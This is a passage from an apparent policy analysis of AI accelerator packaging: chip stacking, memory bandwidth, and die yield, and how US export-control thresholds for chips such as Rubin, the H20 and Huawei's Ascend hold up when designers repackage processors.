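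Power use also grew quickly. Rubin uses almost six times as much power as the A100, but its 16-bit performance per watt is only 2.2 times as high. That is annual growth of 34 per cent for power and 14 per cent for efficiency. Over a longer period, most of the performance growth came from efficiency. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) tracked Nvidia's fastest data-centre chip of each year from 2007 to 2025 and found that 16-bit performance per watt grew by 55 per cent a year and power by 9 per cent.

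The comparison puts Rubin at a slight disadvantage, because Nvidia designed it mainly for number formats with fewer bits, and it may not draw its full 2,300 W on 16-bit work. Even when calculated from each chip's highest TPP, efficiency grew by only 30 per cent a year. Nvidia has raised the package's compute ceiling largely by finding ways to supply much more power and remove the extra heat.

### How much computing fits in a footprint?

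A stack can't run faster than its cooler allows, so the footprint ceiling follows from two numbers. If q is the heat flux the cooler can remove, in watts per mm², and e is the energy of one operation, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), then q/e is the number of operations per second, in trillions, that each mm² of footprint can support. Multiplying by the bit length b gives

$$\text{TPP per mm}^2\text{ of footprint} = \frac{b\,q}{e}$$

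Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the H100 at about 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> 16-bit operations per joule, or 0.71 picojoules each. For the heat flux, 200 W/cm² (2 W/mm²) is near the top of what TSMC's lidless cold plate removed in the laboratory. The ceiling is then

$$\frac{16 \times 2}{0.71} \approx 45\ \text{TPP per mm}^2$$

The ceiling is 45 TPP per mm² regardless of how many dies are stacked. A flat H100 already has 19.4 TPP per mm², so the cooler could support 2.3 such dies at full speed in one footprint. A manufacturer could stack ten, but they would all have to run slower to keep the total at 45. If the cooler removed 370 W/cm², as TSMC's silicon pillars did, the ceiling would be about 84 TPP per mm².

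Rubin gets about 61 TPP from each watt, compared with 23 for the H100, so its ceiling at 200 W/cm² is about 122 TPP/mm². A flat Rubin is already at 82, so the ceiling allows only one and a half tiers in total. Nvidia has used up much of the room for stacking by making the flat chip denser and hotter.

Both calculations count the memory's power against the logic's power limit. This suits a stack with memory on top of the logic, where all the heat leaves through the same surface. If the memory sits beside the logic instead, the logic could use somewhat more power.

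To raise the footprint ceiling, a designer needs a better cooler or less energy per operation. Packaging can help with the second.

### Less energy spent moving data

In Ho and colleagues' table of typical energy use, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules. Sending one bit across a chip takes 0.6, reading one bit from DRAM about 5, and sending one bit off the chip between 1 and 10. Fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM therefore takes about 80 picojoules, the same energy as about 530 operations, so chips reuse each number many times after fetching it.

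The H100 uses 0.71 picojoules per operation overall, nearly five times what the arithmetic alone uses. Most of the remaining energy goes to wires, caches and control circuits inside the die, which packaging doesn't affect. At full bandwidth, the H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second from memory. At 5 picojoules per bit, that takes 134 W, or 19 per cent of the chip's 700 W.

If stacking the memory on the processor cut the energy needed to move each bit from 5 picojoules to 0.6, the same as for an on-chip wire, the H100 would save about 118 W. It could then do 20 per cent more arithmetic for the same power, which would raise its footprint ceiling from 45 to about 54. A real stack would save less, because the DRAM would still use energy to read its own cells.

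The potential saving is larger on newer chips because they have much more bandwidth. At 22 terabytes per second and the same 5 picojoules per bit, Rubin's memory would use 880 W, 38 per cent of the package's power. Its HBM4 probably needs less energy per bit, but memory traffic is using a growing share of the power.

### Faster memory keeps processors busy

The best-documented gain from packaging is in memory bandwidth. HBM became practical only when manufacturers could put it on an interposer with the processor. When Nvidia first used HBM in 2016, bandwidth rose from at most 333 gigabytes per second in the previous generation to 732, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

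In the earlier example of a chatbot serving one user from a model with 70 billion weights, Rubin's 22 terabytes per second would allow about 314 tokens per second, compared with the H100's 48. (Nvidia's product page gives 19.2 terabytes per second, which would make it 274.)

Processing speed has still tended to grow faster than memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed per unit of bandwidth grew by 30 per cent a year in the fastest chips, so software has to reuse data more and more to keep the arithmetic units busy. ServeTheHome calls the MI455X a rare exception because its bandwidth is 2.9 times that of the MI355X. That is true at 16 bits, where speed doubled, but at 4 and 8 bits speed rose fourfold and again outpaced bandwidth.

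Nvidia makes much larger claims for Rubin, but they don't isolate the effect of packaging. It projects that a rack of Rubins will need a quarter as many GPUs as the previous generation to train a certain kind of model, which is about what the difference in TPP would suggest. It also claims up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt in inference. TPP per watt roughly doubled, so the remaining factor of five would have to come from memory, faster links, software and the choice of workload.

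### More working silicon from each wafer

Huawei's newest chip shows that the compute ceiling for a package can fall while total compute rises. The Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, and the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm², according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Huawei's roadmap gives the new package a TPP of 8,000, down from 12,500. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason, since Huawei now depends much more on the Chinese foundry SMIC, whose process is less mature than TSMC's.

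Using the yield formula from Graening and colleagues and the same illustrative defect figures as before, which are not SMIC's, 21 per cent of the larger dies would work and 35 per cent of the smaller ones. Huawei would need 4.7 mm² of wafer for each working mm² with the larger dies and 2.9 mm² with the smaller ones, so it would get about 60 per cent more working silicon from the same wafers by using the smaller dies.

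Splitting a large die gains less than the formula suggests, because designers can also deal with defects by switching off the faulty cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the H100's die has 18,432 of Nvidia's basic arithmetic cores and that Nvidia sells it with at most 16,896 switched on. A die can therefore lose 8 per cent of its cores to defects and still be sold at full price.

### More silicon at a lower voltage

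Switching energy rises with the square of the voltage, so an H100 that could run at half speed on 0.6 V instead of 0.8 V would use 56 per cent as much energy per operation. Two such dies would match one at full speed and use about 394 W instead of 700 W. Stacking fits the second die into the same footprint, which is roughly what Huawei did in its phone processor.

Whether running more silicon at lower speed is worthwhile depends on which input is scarce. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in August 2023 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. A buyer who added a second H100 and ran both at half speed would spend another $30,000 to save about $1,300 on electricity. A company that makes its own chips pays much less than that for a die, so the gap between cost and savings is smaller for Google or Huawei than for Nvidia's customers.

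The calculation is different for an operator who can't get more electricity at any price. In the same example, a site with a fixed power supply could do 1.8 times as much computing with about 3.6 times as many dies. Nvidia already sells a power-management system that does a mild version of this. It says the system lets an operator install up to 40 per cent more Rubins on the same supply by running them at "energy-efficient operating points". A 100-megawatt site could then hold 40,000 GPUs, at 2,500 W each including processors, networking and cooling. Those GPUs are spread over hundreds of racks, so the saving doesn't depend on stacking.

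Voltage can't fall indefinitely. Lower voltage slows circuits, so they leak current for longer during each operation, and at some point the extra leakage uses more energy than the lower voltage saves. Ho and colleagues cite simulations that put the minimum voltage at around 0.2 V and another estimate that practical circuits need at least 0.5 V.

### How far could energy per operation fall?

Ho and colleagues estimated the energy-efficiency limit for conventional digital chips. They added the energy needed to switch the transistors in a simple 4-bit multiplier to the energy needed to charge the wires between them, drawing each uncertain quantity at random from a plausible range. Their central estimate, converted to 16 bits, is about 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. They interpret this as an even chance that efficiency stops improving by that point.

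The remaining improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold, because one standard deviation is a factor of five either way. The estimate leans towards optimism because it counts the short wires inside the arithmetic unit but not the longer ones to memory. But it also excludes some technologies that might do better, such as optical links and circuits that recover their switching energy.

At the physical limit of efficiency, 207 times the H100's, the footprint ceiling at 200 W/cm² would be about 9,300 TPP per mm², far above the 45 at the H100's own efficiency. If efficiency grew 55 per cent a year, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, chips would reach that limit about 12 years after the H100. At 14 per cent a year, the rate between the A100 and Rubin, they would take about 40 years.

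Packaging can supply only a small part of that improvement. Even under the generous assumption about stacked memory, the H100 gained 20 per cent. The rest would have to come from smaller transistors, shorter wires inside the die, lower voltages and simpler control circuits.

### Interposers, warping and the supply of memory

Adding more dies side by side requires a larger interposer. Rubin's two computing dies and eight memory stacks cover about 2,700 mm², or 3.1 times the reticle limit, if each stack takes up 121 mm² as in HBM3. In 2025 Nvidia announced a successor, Rubin Ultra, for the second half of 2027. Glenn Lockwood's summary of the announcement lists four reticle-limited dies and 16 memory stacks, which would cover twice the area.

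Interposers are cut from round wafers, and larger squares waste more of the wafer. A 300 mm wafer holds about 17 squares of 52 mm, each with room for two of Rubin's computing dies, or 34 dies in total. It holds only seven squares of 73 mm, which have twice the area and room for four dies each, or 28 in total. If interposers were the bottleneck, the larger package would cut the number of dies a company could ship by 18 per cent.

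Larger packages also bend more. Silicon expands by about 2.6 millionths of its length per °C, and the plastic-based board under it by about 15 millionths. As a package 73 mm across cools by 200°C after soldering, the board would shrink by about 0.18 mm more than the silicon if the two were not joined. That is more than the typical distance between two solder bumps, and the strain can bow the package and break connections. Loh and Swaminathan compare the problem to a city on an island: silicon already covers most of the package, and a larger package is expensive and mechanically difficult, so designers stack silicon vertically.

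Stacking dies adds bonding steps, and one bad joint can ruin a package of good dies. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* describes how AMD bonds four computing dies to each of two base dies. With 12 memory stacks, the package has 22 main parts. If each part is attached successfully 99 per cent of the time, only 80 per cent of packages work. Raising that rate to 99.9 per cent increases the share of working packages to 98 per cent. Allen's sources said that about three quarters of Huawei's 910C packages worked. The 910C has two dies and eight memory stacks, which implies a success rate of about 97 per cent for each part.

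Each of these packages also needs HBM. AMD uses 12 stacks per package, which works out to about 13,400 TPP per stack, while Nvidia uses eight, which works out to 17,500. Nvidia could therefore ship 30 per cent more TPP than AMD from the same supply of HBM, though with less memory per unit of TPP. ServeTheHome says the slow growth of DRAM density now holds back every chip designer. AMD's package has four more stacks than the MI355X but only 1.5 times the capacity.

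### The largest possible package

Cerebras avoids both HBM and interposers by leaving the wafer whole. Its WSE-3 spreads 44 gigabytes of SRAM among 900,000 small cores, so data travels only a short distance. The chip routes around defective cores. Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion operations per second, but that figure relies on sparsity, or skipping zeros. Without sparsity, the chip probably performs about 16,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, judging from its core count and clock speed, which gives a TPP of about 250,000.

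The WSE-3's TPP is by far the highest in the table and equals that of 16 H100s, but the chip has 57 times as much silicon as one H100. A wafer of the same size holds about 60 H100 dies. If only half of them worked, they would still have almost twice the TPP of the WSE-3. The Cerebras system also delivers about half as much TPP per watt as the H100. Customers buy it for its very fast memory, which helps it answer single users quickly. Someone maximizing TPP from a fixed supply of wafers or electricity would choose smaller chips.

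### Can packaging make up for China's older processes?

China is the main test of whether packaging can raise the total, because US controls limit its access to advanced manufacturing but not its ability to join chips together. Huawei compensates by connecting very large numbers of weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs for a combined 16-bit speed of about 300,000 trillion operations per second, almost twice that of a rack of 72 Nvidia B200s. But SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's system draws about 560 kW, compared with about 120 kW for Nvidia's rack, so each operation takes about 2.5 times as much electricity.

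The next systems are much larger. In *Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processor*, Peddie describes units of 8,192 chips that Huawei can combine into a cluster of more than 524,000 chips. At the roadmap's 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second per chip, one unit matches the computing speed of about 470 Rubins, which fill six and a half racks. The full cluster matches about 30,000 Rubins, which would fit on a 75-megawatt site by Nvidia's figures.

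Huawei's cluster would need far more power. TrendForce, citing the Chinese site Mydrivers, reports that the Atlas 350, a card built on one version of the chip, draws 600 W. At that rate, 524,000 chips would draw about 315 megawatts before networking and cooling. The card is also slower than Huawei promised in its roadmap. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* reports that Huawei claims 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations per second for it. That is about 10 TPP per watt, compared with 23 for the H100 and 61 for Rubin.

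Memory is a second weakness. The 910C reads data at 3.2 terabytes per second, while the first version of the 950 reads only 1.6, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. That is slower than an A100 from 2020. Huawei says it now makes its own HBM, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* (2025) called "a pretty bold claim". A second version of the 950, with 4 terabytes per second, is due in the last quarter of 2026. If Huawei ships it in volume, the memory gap will narrow, though Rubin will still have about five times the bandwidth.

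The case for Huawei's approach is that buyers need a working cluster rather than a good chip, and that a country with plenty of electricity can accept an inefficient cluster. Better links between chips help make such a cluster usable, and Huawei is investing heavily in them. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* describes a planned unit of up to 4,096 Ascend 960s, with 5,500 optical engines placed close to the processors instead of 48,000 separate optical modules. The unit's rated speed works out at about 15,600 TPP per chip, so Huawei would match the H100 roughly five years after Nvidia released it. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* reports plans for a cluster of almost a million such chips in 2027.

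Huawei's difficulty is making enough chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that its production capacity was 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and will fall to 2.2 per cent in 2027. Packaging and networking let Huawei combine its chips into one very large machine, but they don't increase its supply of chips. Even for the 910C, much of the supply came from dies that TSMC made for Sophgo. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that such a gap will last, and point out that Britain's export ban on textile machinery failed to stop other countries from industrialising. But their argument is about China's factories catching up, and packaging could at most give the factories more time to do so.

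Another proposal is to use older factories, which China has in greater numbers. In late 2025 Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University, suggested bonding 14-nanometre logic directly to 18-nanometre DRAM and said the result could rival Nvidia's 4-nanometre chips. Press reports put the design's efficiency at 2 trillion operations per second per watt.

Nvidia's V100, which TSMC made on a 12-nanometre process, shows how hard that would be. It performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 300 W, or 2.4 picojoules per operation. At 200 W/cm², logic with that efficiency has a footprint ceiling of about 13 TPP per mm², so it couldn't match a single flat H100, at 19.4, however many tiers were stacked. Putting the memory on top wouldn't close the gap, because the V100's memory takes only about 36 W at full bandwidth, by the same estimate as before, and eliminating all of that would raise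 the ceiling to about 15.

A 14-nanometre chip designed today could do better than the V100, which used much of its area for other kinds of work. It could also run at a lower voltage and use more silicon to make up for the lost speed.

At 16 bits, the claimed 2 trillion operations per second per watt would come to 32 TPP per watt, almost five times the V100's 6.7 and 40 per cent more than the H100's 23. At 4 bits, it would come to 8, not far above the V100's figure and about a third of the H100's. The claim can't be judged without the bit length and a measurement by someone outside the project.

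## Which definition holds up best when packaging changes?

A hardware limit should give the same result for the same computing power, however a manufacturer arranges the silicon. One can test a definition by repackaging a processor that is over the limit, without removing any computing power, and checking whether it is still over.

Suppose the processor has two logic dies side by side in one package, with HBM. Its designer could make any of these changes:

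- cut each die into smaller chiplets
- add idle silicon to the dies
- stack one die on the other
- ship the dies and the memory separately, for another company to assemble
- put each die in its own package with half the memory, and link the packages with fast copper or optical connections

The table shows what happens to the figure a regulator would measure, assuming the dies keep running at the same speed. Where the figure falls, the designer may be able to get under the limit.

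| Measure | Smaller chiplets | Idle silicon | Stacking | Shipped in parts | Linked packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP per die | Falls | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| TPP per package | Same | Same | Same | Falls | Falls |
| TPP per mm² of die area | Same | Falls | Same | Same | Same |
| TPP per mm² of footprint | Same | Falls | Rises | Same | Same |
| Transistors per package | Same | Same, or rises if estimated from area | Same | Falls | Falls |
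| Memory bandwidth per package | Same | Same | Same | Zero for the dies | Falls |
| Rated power per package | Same | Same | Same | No rating yet | Falls |
| Summed TPP of a data centre | Same | Same | Same | Unknown until installed | Same |

TPP per package and TPP per mm² of die area fail under different packaging changes. None of the five changes alone gets a processor under both limits, so the designer has to split the processor across packages and also add die area. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,350 needs about 735 mm² of logic to stay outside 3A090. That is six times the area its circuits would take up at the H100's density, and about 26 times the area at Rubin's.

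This makes the pair the best starting point for a definition, and BIS chose it in 2023. Its main gap is that the density tests don't apply to pieces with a TPP below 1,600.

### What each workaround costs and who could notice it

A limit per die fails in only one column, but designers can exploit that failure at almost no cost, because smaller dies have better yields and often save money. The company that packages the chip would know how many dies it contains, and a laboratory could find out by taking the product apart. Regulators can avoid the problem by measuring the whole package instead of each die.

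Idle silicon uses up wafers, which are expensive and scarce. The foundry that makes the idle silicon is well placed to notice it but has no reason to object if the customer pays. If the rule measures the whole package, the footprint is easier to inflate, because the designer only has to enlarge the board under the dies.

Stacking doesn't get a processor under any of these limits, though it can push one over a footprint limit.

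A designer who ships parts separately needs a supply of HBM, which has its own limit, and a packaging company willing to assemble the parts. The designer also bears the losses in assembly. The packaging company can see the assembled product, but the foundry can't.

Linked packages are the hardest case. Each package needs its own board, power supply and memory connections. By Ho and colleagues' figures, moving 900 gigabytes per second off a chip also takes 7 to 72 W, compared with about 4 W across a die. Even 72 W is only about a tenth of an H100's power, so a buyer who can't get a larger chip would probably accept it.

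Buyers who combine weaker chips may also go undetected. Ansari points out that export controls are based on the assumption that someone can detect this, but don't provide a way to do it. Cloud companies' billing records include the number of chips, the hours used and the network layout, but they don't cover a company's own data centre. Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster, but they can't alone distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

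A meter on the chip could count operations directly. Ansari describes a proposal for 10,000 small security blocks that would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. The H100 already has counters for operations and link traffic, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them.

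### The definitions in Congress

Bills in the US Congress would write a chip definition into law and add tests for bandwidth. The first was the GAIN AI Act, which would have required sellers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Tom's Hardware reported that an early version defined a chip as "advanced" if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 or a density above 3.2. The amendment printed in the Congressional Record in September 2025 also set a policy of denying licences for chips with a "total processing power" of 4,800 or more (U.S. Congress, 2025).

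The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* uses 3A090's combined limits instead (a TPP of 4,800, or 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2). It also counts a data-centre chip as advanced if its memory bandwidth reaches 1,400 gigabytes per second, its interconnect bandwidth reaches 1,100, or their sum reaches 1,700.

The later version's combined tests exclude some small chips that the early version would have covered, such as Nvidia's L2, which has a TPP of 1,544 and a density of 5.2. But they also let chipmakers avoid coverage by adding area to lower a chip's density. The early version would have covered a chip with a TPP of 3,000 spread over 2,000 mm², which gives a density of 1.5. The later version doesn't cover it if the chip's memory and links are slow enough.

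The bandwidth test closes the gap exposed by the H20, whose memory bandwidth is almost three times the limit. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes the bill as partly a response to President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China. A chip that meets any one of the tests is covered, so a designer can't avoid the controls by slowing only the links between chips, as Nvidia did with the A800.

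A designer could still divide an H20 into three packages, each with a TPP of 789 and 1,333 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. To keep each package's combined memory and link bandwidth under 1,700 gigabytes per second, its links would have to stay below about 367, compared with 900 for the H20. That would slow training but matter much less for answering users. With a typical model of 70 billion weights, the packages would exchange about 3 megabytes for each token. At that link speed, the transfer takes under 10 microseconds, plus a delay each time an exchange starts, while reading the weights takes over 17 milliseconds.

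Dividing memory bandwidth by logic area would give the same figure for the three packages as for the H20, about 4.9 gigabytes per second per mm². The bill doesn't do this for processors, so its bandwidth test has the same weakness as TPP per package.

### A second, stricter class of chip

Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the 2025 defence bill after Nvidia led a lobbying effort against it with White House support, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act's thresholds reappeared in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), which would give Congress 30 days to block a proposed licence.

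In April 2026 the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) kept those numbers for "covered" chips and added a class of "restricted" ones. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) uses the same two classes and would require officials to deny every licence to send a restricted chip to a company in China. A data-centre chip is restricted if it meets any one of these tests:

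- a TPP of at least 21,000
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21
- a first sale date after 1 January 2026, and a TPP and density high enough to make it a covered chip

The table applies the Senate text to existing chips and to an imaginary new product, half a B200 in its own package.

| Chip | TPP | TPP per mm² | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | 864 | Neither |
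| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Covered, by bandwidth |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Covered |
| AMD MI325X | 20,912 | 8.7 | 6,000 | Covered |
| Half a B200, sold as a new chip | 18,000 | about 21 | 4,000 | Restricted |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | about 21 | 8,000 | Restricted |

Half a B200 shows why several tests hold up better than one. Its TPP of 18,000 is under the limit, but its density is over 21 if the die is smaller than about 857 mm², almost exactly the largest die that a standard exposure can make. Nvidia could try to pad the die to that size, but the date test would still restrict the chip because it would be a new product.

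Under the date test, officials could license an H200 but would have to refuse a new chip with a third of its TPP. The test also leaves unclear what counts as a new chip. If Nvidia put the H200's existing die in a new package with more memory, the "integrated circuit" would be new only if that term means the package rather than the die.

The bills also cover chips that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to controlled ones. Officials could use that wording to control a chip that narrowly misses every threshold, but a company couldn't be sure from a new chip's data sheet whether it was controlled.

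Eastland reported in December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to include the AI OVERWATCH Act in the final defence bill with minimal changes, though they had not yet released the text. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the White House added provisions on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres.

### How should the numbers change over time?

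Fixed numbers let companies plan, and officials can't quietly relax them. Tom's Hardware reports that another bill, the SAFE CHIPS Act, would limit chips sold to China to the level of the H20 and AMD's MI308 until 2028.

Whether a fixed limit becomes stricter or looser over time depends on its unit. The TPP limit of 4,800 was 30 per cent of the H100's TPP and is about 3 per cent of Rubin's, so it has become much stricter relative to the best chips. Limits on transistors and power become looser, because newer chips have more TPP per transistor and per watt. A chip with 30 billion transistors has a TPP of about 2,800 at the A100's ratio of TPP to transistors and about 15,000 at the ratio of AMD's MI455X. A limit of 700 W would have allowed a TPP of about 16,000 with the H100's efficiency and would allow about 43,000 with Rubin's. Part of each increase comes from shorter number formats, but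 a regulator who limited transistors or power would have to keep lowering the limit.

The EU's limit on training runs has also fallen behind. Ansari notes that the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months, and that the AI Act allows updates to the limit but gives no formula for them. He cites Erben and colleagues' recommendation to raise the limit from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations and review it periodically. At that rate, growth in computation would offset the tenfold increase in about 20 months.

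The bills in Congress combine fixed numbers with a delay before officials can revise them:

| Bill | Earliest change | What officials could do |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act, Senate text | 36 months after it becomes law | Add tests, after public comment |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, House text of December 2025 | 18 months after the government sends Congress a strategy | Add or change tests by majority vote of an interagency committee |
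| AI OVERWATCH Act, Senate text of April 2026 | 24 months after a strategy | The same, after consulting Congress, if national security doesn't suffer |

These delays are long for this industry. In the roughly two years between the B200 and Rubin, the TPP of Nvidia's best package nearly quadrupled. The AI OVERWATCH Act also fixes how exporters calculate TPP and density, using the version of 3A090 in force on a set date. The GAIN AI Act uses whichever version is current, so BIS could update the method if a new kind of package made it unclear, for example, how to count an HBM base die that does AI arithmetic. But BIS could also narrow the law by changing how exporters measure die area.

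The limit could also be set relative to the best chip on sale. If the limit had stayed at 30 per cent of the leading American chip, it would now be about 49,000, and the B200 would need no licence. This keeps the lead proportionally constant, but restricted buyers get far more computing power than before. Chipmakers could also raise the limit by advertising a high speed in an unusual number format, as the MI355X's 6-bit rating shows.

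Officials could instead base the limit on Chinese chips. A House amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a report on Chinese AI chips that includes their total processing power. But a limit tied to Huawei's newest package would have fallen from 12,500 to 8,000 when Huawei moved from the 910C to the 950, even though the smaller dies probably let it make more working silicon.

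A relative test makes more sense for a country's total processing power than for individual packages. The U.S. Senate bill would require officials to certify that each licence won't harm the US advantage over the buyer's country in total installed processing power. Packaging can't affect that comparison, but someone would have to count the chips in both countries.

In *Part III* of a report on hardware safeguards, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a treaty that requires certain AI chips to carry a tamper-resistant processor, which could prove what the chip had been doing. They decline to specify numerical limits, which they expect governments to renegotiate continually as technology changes. They would set a low threshold for merely registering a chip, because keeping a register costs little. This is a sensible way to handle an imprecise definition, because the limit can cover many borderline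 designs if a mistake means only some extra paperwork for a company.

### Does any hardware limit just invite the next workaround?

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue in *Whack-a-Chip* that the whole approach is futile. Each limit gives chipmakers a reason to sell a chip just below it, and better software makes the permitted chips more useful. For example, Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,285. After the 2023 rule, Nvidia made the RTX 4090D for China, with about 11 per cent fewer active cores and a TPP of roughly 4,700.

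Their main case is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. According to a file published with the model, Tencent trained it on H20s. The released training script is weaker evidence. It is written for Nvidia data-centre chips, eight to a machine, with fast direct links, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the code alone isn't enough to tell an H20 from an A100 or H100. Companies also publish such scripts so that others can fine-tune a finished model by training it a little further on their own data. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, so a script that runs on H20s doesn't show how many chips Tencent used to create the model.

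Gupta and colleagues also understate the H20's handicap when they put its performance at three quarters of the H100's, because at 16 bits it does 15 per cent as much arithmetic. Hunyuan-Large uses 52 billion weights for each token, and Tencent reported training it on about 7 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that would take 10,000 H20s about 43 days. About 1,500 H100s could do it in the same time. The limit didn't stop Tencent from training the model, but it raised the number of chips needed nearly sevenfold.

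Their point about software is stronger. Tencent used a "mixture of experts" design, which reduces the arithmetic by passing each token through only part of the model. Shorter numbers also help, since they can double a chip's speed without changing its TPP. Nvidia used its driver to stop RTX 4090s from exchanging data directly, but in 2024 the start-up Tiny Corp released a modified driver that restored the feature. A regulator who limits interconnect bandwidth would therefore need to know whether the hardware or only the software enforces the limit.

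Events since 2024 partly support the objection. The US government later reversed its April 2025 restriction on the H20. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less-advanced chips in the China region in the three months to October 2026, although it had stopped selling licensed H200s there. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman who opposes the new bills, says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. If they all had the Ascend 950's planned TPP of 8,000, their combined TPP would equal that of about 290,000 H100s. The former congressman blames the controls for this growth, but China might have supported its own chipmakers anyway.

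Aarne and Petrie argue instead that the October 2023 revision covered the chips that mattered, so widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds. They cite other work for this and give no quantities. Legal workarounds did not end, because Nvidia introduced the H20, the L20 and the RTX 4090D after the revision. But the legal option did get much worse. The H20 has less than a sixth of the TPP of the H800, which Chinese companies could buy before the revision.

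If buyers turn to smuggling, the definition is probably working, because nobody needs to smuggle a chip that is legal to buy. The remaining problem is enforcement, which a different threshold wouldn't solve. Congress is addressing that separately through the Chip Security Act, which Eastland says would require exported AI chips to have location tracking or some other way of monitoring inventory.

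Aarne and Petrie respond to the point about software that most advances that help a developer with 1,000 chips also help one with 100,000, so the developer with more chips stays ahead. They expect the leaders to use their better models to build defences against whatever the others can do. How far this answers Gupta and colleagues depends on what the limit is for. A government can accept steady gains in software if it wants to preserve a lead, but not if it wants to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach, because the number of chips needed for that capability falls every year.
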